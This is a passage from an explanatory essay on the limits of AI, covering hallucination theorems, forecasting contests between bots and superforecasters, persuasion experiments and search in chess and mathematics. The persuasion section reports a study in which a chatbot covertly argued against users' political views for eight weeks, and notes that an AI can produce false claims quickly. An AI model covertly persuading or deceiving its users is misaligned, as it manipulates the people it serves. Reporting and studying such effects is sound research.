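steps that it can't solve in r, however small ε is. They began with a known theorem that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. Because transformers and computers can imitate each other at a moderate cost, this immediately gives a large gap, between r steps and r⁹. To narrow it, they added meaningless symbols to the input, which makes the input longer and so raises any limit that depends on its length. If a small increase in steps didn't help at one level, this trick would show that it didn't help at the next level either, and so on until the result contradicted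 the large gap. Unlike the result about the balls, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

The theorems show that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training will produce it or that it will carry out every step correctly. They also don't account for the computing resources required. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for a number of steps that grows as some power of the input's length would often be impractical. The earlier finding that models without a chain of thought manage only three-minute questions fits the theory, but the theory can't be used to predict the three-minute limit.

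Tools often make a long chain of thought unnecessary. A model with a code interpreter can write a few lines of code that track a million swaps in about a second. A real model can also take in only a limited number of pieces of text at a time, such as 256,000, and external memory helps with this. In 2023 the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans showed that an existing language model could imitate any computer if it could store text in an outside memory and read it back. Agents that keep notes in files already work roughly this way.

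Engineers can also change the design. A recurrent neural network reads its input in order and updates a memory as it goes. In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, a single-layer recurrent network learned to track rearrangements of five objects, while transformers with a fixed number of layers failed as the sequences got longer. But reading in order makes recurrent networks slow to train. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. *M²RNN* (2026) is one attempt to make recurrent networks practical for large language models.

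### Must every model make false statements?

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents with confidence, such as a reference to an article that doesn't exist. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu et al., 2024) uses a diagonal argument, like the one for the halting problem, to prove that no model can avoid hallucinations entirely. Xu and colleagues number all the models and all the possible questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's reply, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. A more elaborate version makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

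The proof by Xu and colleagues assumes very little about the models, so a better design or better training data can't get around it. But it defines the correct answers in terms of the models' replies, so that every model gets some wrong. The capital of Peru doesn't depend on what any model replies, so the proof gives no reason to expect a wrong answer to a question like that. It also counts "I don't know" as an error, because that isn't the assigned answer. The proof therefore shows that no model can answer every conceivable question correctly, but not that every model must make false statements.

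Infinitely many errors can also be very rare. A model that is wrong about every question longer than a million words and right about all the others makes infinitely many errors, but hardly anyone would ever see one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem and argues that enough good training data can make hallucinations as improbable as developers like.

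The diagonal proof also applies to people. If a person's answers follow some program, that program is on the list. Even if they don't, anyone can define the "correct" answer to a question as one that person wouldn't give.

### Telling true from false

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a more informative result, which connects a model's false statements to how well it can tell valid statements from invalid ones. Suppose we test a model on a collection of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors chosen at random. We count the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a high enough probability. If it classifies a fraction m of the statements wrongly, then the share of errors in what it writes is at least

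2m − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid answers to a question and E is the number of invalid ones. The last term, δ, is the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities are from the actual frequencies.

For example, suppose a model has to name the birthday of someone whose birthday never appeared in its training text. The model can't tell the one right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it misclassifies half of the test statements. If it is well calibrated, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, the rate expected from picking a date at random. If the model could always recognise the right date, m would be zero and the formula would set no minimum.

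Kalai and colleagues also show that rare facts cause errors even if the training text contains no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect a model trained only to predict text to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When they asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, none gave the right title or year.

The result doesn't depend on the transformer design, and it covers models that search the web. But a model that can look up a birthday can easily tell the right date from the wrong ones, so its minimum error rate is much lower. A person who had to name a stranger's birthday without looking it up would be wrong as often as a model that couldn't look it up.

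### Saying "I don't know"

In the birthday example, the model has to name a date. A program that answers from a table of checked facts, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. It says "I don't know" far more often than people write it, which makes it a badly calibrated predictor of text, so δ is large and the formula no longer gives a minimum. This is why Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in an earlier paper called *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), warned readers not to conclude from the title that hallucination is inevitable.

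Developers can therefore reduce hallucinations by training models to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model always does at least as well by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in their instructions. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises a model's score on average only when the model is more than 75% sure of its answer.

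Figures OpenAI published in September 2025 show how much declining to answer can reduce false statements. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. A newer model of similar size, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. The newer model gave slightly fewer correct answers, but only about a third as many wrong ones.

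A model that answers more questions correctly doesn't necessarily decline to answer the others. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of its factual questions correctly, more than any other model at the time. But the model gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining questions instead of declining, so it got about 41% of all the questions wrong. Both tests used difficult questions and did not let the models search the web, so hallucination should be less common in ordinary use. Newer models have since replaced all three.

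### Do the limits grow with the models?

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make the much broader argument that five weaknesses will persist in language models however large they become: hallucination, poor use of long inputs, unreliable reasoning, trouble with retrieved documents and trouble connecting images with text.

Their case for hallucination begins with the diagonal theorem. (The theorem that every model fails infinitely often is true, but their printed proof contains a slip, because its formula selects each model only once.) They add that a model that has to answer yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many cases of the halting problem. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could correct those with a table and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible. But a model that can also answer "I don't know" might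 never give a false answer, just as Microsoft's Terminator tool could give up on difficult programs.

Mohsin and colleagues also consider N unrelated yes-or-no facts, which a model can only memorise. They conclude that to get the chance of error down to ε, a model needs at least on the order of

(N/ε²) × log N

examples, leaving out a term for how confident we want to be. They say this would exceed any feasible amount of training text when N is in the millions. But their proof starts from a formula for how many examples are enough, which can't show that fewer wouldn't do. If the examples are correct, a model that memorises perfectly needs to see each fact only once. For a million facts, that takes about 14 million random draws, which is very little for models that train on trillions of words.

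They also argue that if 2 or 3% of the claims in the training text are false, the model's error rate can't fall much below that. This is true if the errors are all alike, as when many people repeat the same myth. But random errors can cancel out, as they did for the network that learned to read handwritten digits even though most of its training labels were wrong.

Their evidence about rare facts is stronger. They report that fewer than 40% of GPT-4's statements about obscure people were correct, compared with more than 90% for very famous people. This matches what Kalai and colleagues would predict. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, and a model that can search doesn't need to have memorised the details of an obscure person's life. People also know less about obscure people than about famous ones, and nobody could memorise a million arbitrary facts from one reading.

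### Is language too narrow a channel?

Perhaps a model could know everything and still fail because users can't tell it exactly what they want. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, treat a prompt as a message that can carry only a limited amount of information. Suppose the user might want any one of K equally likely tasks, and B bits of information about the right one reach the part of the system that does the work. They prove that the average loss is at least

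a × d × (1 − (B + 1)/log₂ K)

whenever this is positive. Here a is the share of requests that come from this group of tasks, and d is the smallest loss from treating two different tasks as if they were the same.

If there are 1,024 tasks, log₂ K is 10. If only 4 bits get through, the bracket is one half, so the system loses at least half of a × d on average, however good it is at the tasks. If 9 bits get through, the minimum loss falls to zero. Even a two-word request can carry almost 20 bits if each word is chosen freely from a list of 1,000. The harder problem is that users may not know exactly what they want or may leave out something important, and Mguni and colleagues point out that a longer prompt doesn't necessarily fix this.

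Their main example is a patient who describes pain on a ten-point scale. If the true severity can be any number from 0 to 1, each point on the scale covers a range of 0.1. The best guess is the middle of the range, which is typically off by about 0.03. More training can't reduce this error, because the patient's answer doesn't specify where in the range the true severity falls.

A doctor who heard only the same number would make the same error, and the paper's description of the example mentions "the clinician (or LLM system)". Doctors usually do better because they can examine the patient and ask more questions. An AI system can also ask questions, look at photographs or read earlier medical records. Mguni and colleagues recommend such additions, so their theorem limits what a single prompt can achieve but does not rule out better results from a system that gathers more information.

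They also prove that there is a minimum loss if the developer forbids the answer the user needs. For example, if a safety rule prevents a system from putting the chance that a case is urgent above 60%, the system can't report a true chance of 90%. A doctor who had to follow that rule would have the same problem, and changing the rule would solve it for both.

### Does every task have a ceiling?

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, objects that the diagonal proofs show that failures must occur without showing how many to expect on a given task. He instead defines a "reliability ceiling" for each task:

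R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output before anyone sees the input, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. If there are eight equally likely answers, the uncertainty is 3 bits. If the input rules out all but two, it removes 2 of the 3 bits, so R* is 2/3. No model can exceed this ceiling, because processing an input can't add information about the desired output.

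R* is 1 for proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs, so this theorem sets no limit on them. Majumdar thinks the ceiling is lower for medical diagnosis and factual questions, but that search, tools or further tests can raise it, in principle to 1. He expects a permanent gap only where the right output depends on taste, as in creative writing. He also argues that errors build up in long outputs and that regular checking slows the buildup.

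Majumdar compares the best scores on existing benchmarks, using the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues. On the mathematics benchmarks where the leading models have similar scores, the top scores are nearly perfect. The leading models also have similar scores on most writing benchmarks, but those scores are well below the maximum. This fits the theory, but disagreement among the graders could produce the same pattern. Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe R* directly.

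Another problem is that the ceiling measures how well a model can guess the output the tester had in mind, rather than how good the model's output is. Thousands of good poems would satisfy a request for a poem about autumn, so the request gives little information about any one of them, and R* is low. A model could still write a better poem than any human poet. Majumdar recognises this problem for code, where he counts all programs that pass the same tests as equivalent, but it is much harder to say which pieces of writing are equally good.

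Majumdar's treatment of factual questions is also doubtful. It counts facts missing from the prompt as unavailable to the model, but the model may have learned them in training. The ceiling therefore holds only if the "input" includes everything the model has already learned.

With that correction, the ceiling applies to people too, since a person with the same information can't recover what it leaves out. In practice, an employee often has more information than an AI system, such as years of conversations with colleagues and a good idea of what the boss likes. That can make the employee more reliable at the same task, but the advantage shrinks as employers give AI systems access to messages, documents and records of past work.

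## How far can anyone predict events or change minds?

Company records can only give an AI system information that already exists. No document contains the result of next year's election, and a person's old messages can't be used to tell for certain whether a new argument will change their mind. Some researchers therefore expect AI to stop improving at both forecasting and persuasion when it is about as good as the best people.

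### The best possible score

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability q, the score is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Suppose the true probability is p. The forecaster's average score is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

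The term (q − p)² is the penalty for getting the probability wrong, and it is zero when the forecaster says exactly p. The remaining error, p(1 − p), is irreducible because it stays the same whatever the forecaster says. If the true probability is 80%, someone who says 60% or 100% will have an average error of 0.20, and no intelligence can average less than 0.16.

But the "true" probability depends on the available information. Suppose polls give each of 100 candidates an 80% chance of winning. Someone who knows the districts well might see that 50 of the candidates have a 95% chance and the other 50 have a 65% chance. The lowest average score this person could achieve is about 0.14. An AI could therefore beat human forecasters either by using the same information better or by finding more information.

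### Why precision buys so little time

In chaotic systems, small errors keep growing. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A millionfold improvement would add about 40 days.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) shows the same effect with a very simple rule. To get an object's position in metres each second, we square its position from the second before and subtract 1.9. If we measure the starting position to within the width of an atom, we can predict the object's path for about 49 seconds. If we measure it a million times more precisely, we can predict the path for 74 seconds. Even if we measure it to within the Planck length, which the paper treats as the finest measurement physics allows, we can predict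 the path for only about three times as long as with the atom-width measurement.

Weather is even harder to predict, because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones. Each improvement in precision therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If one tenfold improvement added four days, the next two days, the next one day, and so on, no amount of precision could add more than eight days. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites two studies from 2019 that put the limit for local weather forecasts at 15 or 16 days, however good the data.

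Machine learning has improved weather forecasts within that range. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its GenCast model was more accurate than the leading European forecasting system on 97% of the measures it tested, up to 15 days ahead. In 2025 the atmospheric scientists Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged the limit itself. When they adjusted the starting conditions they gave GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, its forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days.

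However, they chose those adjustments by looking at the weather that followed, which a real forecaster can't do. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different model, its errors fell much less, so some of the adjustments had probably made up for GraphCast's flaws. Machine learning models may also be a poor guide to the limit. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that one such model didn't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, which causes the limit. The GraphCast experiment is a reason to doubt the two-week limit, but it doesn't provide a way to forecast beyond it.

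### Does foresight limit intelligence?

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes much more broadly that superintelligent machines may be "only minimally, if at all" more capable than people. It defines intelligence by the ability to predict the future and plan for it, and argues that exponential gains in knowledge may bring only linear gains in foresight. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence made a related argument in 2016. As Sotala summarises it in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, extra intelligence brings little benefit beyond some point because the number of possible futures to evaluate grows too fast.

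Many useful predictions don't require following a chaotic system step by step. In the example with the moving object, anyone can predict with certainty that the object will stay between −2 and 2, and better measurements hardly improve that prediction. Similarly, a London shop can safely order more ice cream for July than for January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day next July.

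The paper acknowledges that small improvements in foresight can also be very valuable. A program that predicts share prices five seconds further ahead than its rivals can dominate trading, and an accountant who finds 3% more tax savings will get the clients.

The paper also reports an experiment in which the chess program Stockfish was as likely to choose one of the best moves after examining about 8 million positions as after examining about a billion. This shows diminishing returns, but Stockfish plays far better than any person, so in chess the returns diminish well above the human level.

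Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, but replies that this "does not imply that humans would be particularly close" to them. He bases his case on research into expertise, which suggests that experts learn to recognise familiar situations and to know what should happen next. For example, a fire officer ordered his crew out of a house because the fire was hotter and quieter than a kitchen fire should be. The floor collapsed moments later. The fire was in a basement he didn't know about. He couldn't explain his decision at the time and put it down to extrasensory perception.

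People develop this kind of judgment only if they find out whether they were right. Sotala cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which listed weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among the experts who perform well, and stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts among those who perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn the result, while an intelligence analyst may wait years for an answer and never face the same question again.

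Experts may therefore perform badly because they have had too little useful practice, even if the events themselves are fairly predictable. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' political predictions for years and reported in 2005 that they were barely more accurate than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock later found some people who were much better, whom he called superforecasters, so the experts had not been close to the limit of what can be predicted.

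### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

But the superforecasters might be close to it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025 by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely. But they think there are few real-world tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess. In their view, people's main limitation is speed, and most work doesn't require superhuman speed. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow tools to do the fast parts.

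For many other tasks, they think irreducible error is high and human performance is "essentially near that limit". One is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, where they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. Another is persuading others to act against their own self-interest, where they also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people.

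This contradicts Google DeepMind's working assumption that human ability is not a ceiling for AI. It is also unusually specific for a claim about AI's limits, though Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it leaves some room for argument. They don't know how much to allow for what they call minor human limitations, such as poorly calibrated probabilities in forecasting or impatience in persuasion. They also don't estimate the irreducible error for either task, so their claim that people are near it is a conjecture.

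### AI against superforecasters

The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president. Half of its questions, called dataset questions, come from regularly updated data such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, called market questions, come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index,

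100 × (1 − √Brier)

so that a perfect forecaster would score 100 and someone who always said 50% would score 50. It also adjusts for the difficulty of the questions. In the autumn of 2026, Harford reported a score of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best specialised AI system. Ordinary people averaged 62.8 and general-purpose language models a little over 61.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, divides each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several language models. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about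 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

The institute warned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The superforecasters and the AI systems therefore answered different questions, and the method used to compare them becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* made this its main objection. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says these forecasters normally discuss a question and keep updating their answers. In 2024 they worked largely alone and made few updates. Good Judgment cites research showing that teams forecast better than individuals. It has a commercial reason to defend its superforecasters, but the point is relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since they had teams especially in mind.

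Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price, which summarises what many other people think. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst calculated that submitting the price shown would have scored 70.9 on these questions in August. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both probably added information that the price didn't contain. Hardly any other forecasters did. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better once Dominus had allowed for the number of tests.

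The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some mentioned the prices when explaining their answers. If people and AI systems start from the same price and make small changes to it, they will get similar scores even if both could do much better.

### AI against professionals

Good Judgment prefers contests with fresh human forecasts. In July it pointed out that professionals had been beating AI "by a large margin" in such contests run by the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals' lead in those contests has almost disappeared.

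In these contests, ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, answer the same questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, then combines each group's answers into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions. Its scores depend on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened. A bot score of −20 means that the professionals gave the actual outcomes roughly a fifth more probability than the bots did.

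| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals were still ahead in both 2026 contests, but by too little to rule out luck. In the spring contest, where both teams answered 99 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), Metaculus also ranked the forecasters individually. Professionals took six of the top ten places in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

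Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. A bot came third in spring 2026. On 20 August, a bot was leading the summer contest and five of the top ten were bots, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. The autumn Cup doesn't end until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus.

### A shared ceiling or a crossing?

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that he usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but has found no "decisive refutation" of this prediction. He proposes waiting to see whether AI keeps improving after it reaches the level of the best people. If it stops there, he argues, there may be something special about the human level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too. If it keeps improving, we should expect AI to pass the human level in other skills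 as well. In July 2026, he expected a good indication within one year and a decisive answer within two.

AI drawing level with people can't settle this by itself, because both theories predict the same scores at that point. The recent Metaculus results are also hard to interpret. The bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, but only one point between the spring and the summer. That could be the start of a plateau, but the spring score alone was uncertain by about 3.6 points in either direction, so the bots could have improved by several points without anyone detecting it. Metaculus would need about 1,300 questions to reduce the uncertainty to one point.

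The scores don't show how much room for improvement is left either, because nobody knows the true probabilities of the events. The superforecasters' index on ForecastBench corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. That would be the best possible score if every event had a true probability of about 89% or 11%. If the true probabilities were 95% or 5%, a perfect forecaster would score about 0.048, and half of the superforecasters' error would be avoidable.

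Averaging the two teams' forecasts may be a quicker test than waiting. If the average were reliably more accurate than either team's forecasts, neither team could be at the limit, since nothing can improve on the true probabilities.

AI forecasters also have faults that their developers can probably fix. According to de Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, AI forecasters can't read some web pages that people can, are sometimes overconfident, and sometimes misapply the rules of probability. If they can match the best people despite these faults, fixing the faults should put AI ahead, unless the faults barely affect the scores.

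De Neufville used to think that AI would struggle because it lacks the feel for events that people get from living in the world. He now thinks that people often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that this sort of speed advantage would seldom matter.

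Speed and low cost may also explain how some people make money with AI forecasters that are no more accurate than the best human forecasters. A skilled person might need hours to find and analyse one mispriced bet, while an AI can look for hundreds of them every week. The founder of one start-up told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He didn't expect to repeat this, because his AI had already made most of the easy profits.

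People and machines can also share errors that are not irreducible. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Its example is from the summer of 2026, when they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. A single low forecast is weak evidence of a mistake, since events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but a better forecaster could correct an error that goes in the same direction every year.

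Alexander judged in November that AI equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. It seems to be weaker on conditional ones, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won the next election. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did much worse on these, and experts Alexander spoke to thought it was still behind the best superforecasters. Conditional forecasts are often more useful, because people making decisions want to know what would happen under each option.

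Even a clear win for AI in these contests might not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because their prediction was about geopolitics and Metaculus also asks about other subjects, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. Top forecasters also already use AI for research. If the professionals do this in future contests, AI might never get far ahead of them, however good it becomes.

### Can AI out-argue the best persuaders?

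AI has done better against people in experiments on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 written conversations. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters who had competed at world championships. The experts could choose their issues, do research in advance, practise for hours and win bonuses of £1,000, but the AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that, on policy issues, the AI systems moved people's views about five points further than the debaters and canvassers did.

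The advantage seems to come from providing a lot of information quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human reply speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since the AI's arguments were apparently no better than an expert's of the same length. But it shows that speed matters more in persuasion than they expected. Unless it is deliberately slowed down, an AI can write several paragraphs of relevant facts in a few seconds, which a person can't do.

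AI persuasion is much harder to find outside experiments. Tadepalli argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, we should be able to see it working, but that there is no evidence of this. One possible reason is that people rarely agree to have a long argument about politics with a machine.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could get around this by arguing covertly. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

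Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an open attempt to persuade them. The experiment didn't include human persuaders, so it doesn't show whether people would have done any better if they too had brought up the policy only when it was relevant.

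### Persuading people against their own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, which neither study tests. People can usually tell a researcher that they have changed their mind about a policy without harming their own interests. The economic policy in the eight-week experiment may have affected some participants' incomes, but their survey answers didn't.

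The closest thing to a test is the last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the AI and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give real money to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. However, in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed an earlier study in which an AI tried to persuade people to give up a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that people often give to charity voluntarily. People who give to Save the Children likewise have less money afterwards but may be glad they gave it.

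The results may not carry over to harmful requests. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Accurate information usually puts people off actions that are against their interests, so an AI that relies on it may lose its advantage. But an AI can produce false claims as quickly as accurate ones, and a person may not have time to check them during a conversation.

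Con artists regularly persuade people to act against their own interest, so it can be done, but it is hard to study because a realistic experiment could harm participants. In a safer version, researchers could give participants a bonus and have either an AI or an experienced salesperson try to talk them into returning it to the researchers, not donating it to charity. If the AI succeeded much more often than the salesperson, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to give up this half of their prediction or argue that losing a small bonus is too minor to count.

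## How does AI compare with experts at exhaustive search?

In both forecasting and persuasion, AI owes much of its success to speed. Speed matters even more when solving a problem means finding the answer among a great many possibilities. Computer scientists call this search, and the set of possibilities the search space. A bicycle lock with four dials of ten digits has a search space of 10,000 combinations, and a patient thief can try them all. Trying every possibility is called exhaustive search, or brute force.

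Most interesting problems have far too many possibilities to check them all, so the searcher has to choose which ones to examine. Experts use their training to pick a few promising ones, while computers traditionally examined as many as they could. The best current systems use training to pick promising possibilities and examine as many of those as they can.

### How chess programs search

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. A program that looks one move ahead must examine 35 positions, and each further move, by either player, multiplies the work by about 35. Programs reduce this work by pruning, which means skipping moves that can't affect the decision. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees at least a draw. It then considers a second move and finds that the opponent could answer by winning the queen for nothing. It can reject the second move without examining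 the opponent's other replies.

In the best case, pruning reduces the number of positions d moves ahead from 35^d to about 2 × 35^(d/2), which roughly halves the exponent:

| Moves ahead | Positions without pruning | Positions with the best possible pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million |

A program gets the full saving only if it examines the best moves first, so it needs some idea of which moves are good before searching them. People rely on this kind of judgment almost entirely. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published experiments in which chess players thought aloud while choosing a move. Grandmasters examined better possibilities than good club players did, though not many more.

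IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second. In three minutes it could examine about 36 billion, which without pruning would cover less than seven moves ahead. With pruning, Deep Blue usually looked about twelve moves ahead. It also relied on chess experts, who had helped its programmers write the rules for scoring a position.

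Computers have exhaustively searched chess endgames, in which few pieces are left. A program starts from every possible checkmate and works backwards, marking the positions from which one side can force it. The resulting tables now cover every position with up to seven pieces, and a computer that looks up its moves in them plays perfectly. In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, used such a table to show that two bishops nearly always beat a lone knight, though it can take them 66 moves. Chess books had long taught that the knight could hold out if it reached the right square. But each additional piece multiplies the number of positions by roughly a hundred, and a game starts with 32 pieces, so nobody can extend the tables to the whole of chess.

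Better judgment can replace a lot of calculation. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining only about a thousandth as many positions per second, because its neural network focused its search on the promising ones.

This effect can be large in mathematical proofs. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, with ten plausible options at each step and only one that works. A program choosing at random would succeed once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. One that chose correctly 90% of the time would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts, and at 99% it would succeed more than once in three. Real proofs are easier to find than this, because several routes may work and a model can go back when it notices a mistake. But a modest improvement in judgment can still make an otherwise hopeless search easy.

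### What AI has found by trying many times

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open mathematics problems, and on 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 63% of the results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider normal for research at this level.

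The model made no publishable progress on more than 90% of the problems. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, OpenAI spent about $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made publishable progress. A mathematician who spent a month on each problem would need more than 300 years to try them all.

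Publishing the number of attempts makes the achievement easier to judge. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results, the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't disclosed how many problems its model had failed on. The mathematician Terence Tao had warned of the same gap in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, describing "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Even the October figures don't provide a human baseline, because experts may have spent decades on one open problem and hardly looked at another.

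There is a clearer comparison for elliptic curves, where people had been competing for a record. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form

y² = x³ + Ax + B

where A and B are fractions or whole numbers. Mathematicians look for points on the curve whose coordinates are also fractions. A straight line through two such points normally meets the curve at a third, so a few points can generate infinitely many others. The curve's rank is roughly the number of independent points that one needs to generate all the rest.

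It took people 18 years, until 2024, to raise the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 28 to at least 29. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reports that Claude then found curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Bischoff writes in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that beating the human record took only days. A high-rank curve is very hard to find but easy to check, because a computer only has to confirm that the points the search produced lie on the curve and are independent.

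The searches depended on a human idea about where to look. Noam Elkies, a mathematician at Harvard, pioneered the technique in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The technique starts with a family of curves that all have fairly high rank, then looks for members with even more independent points.

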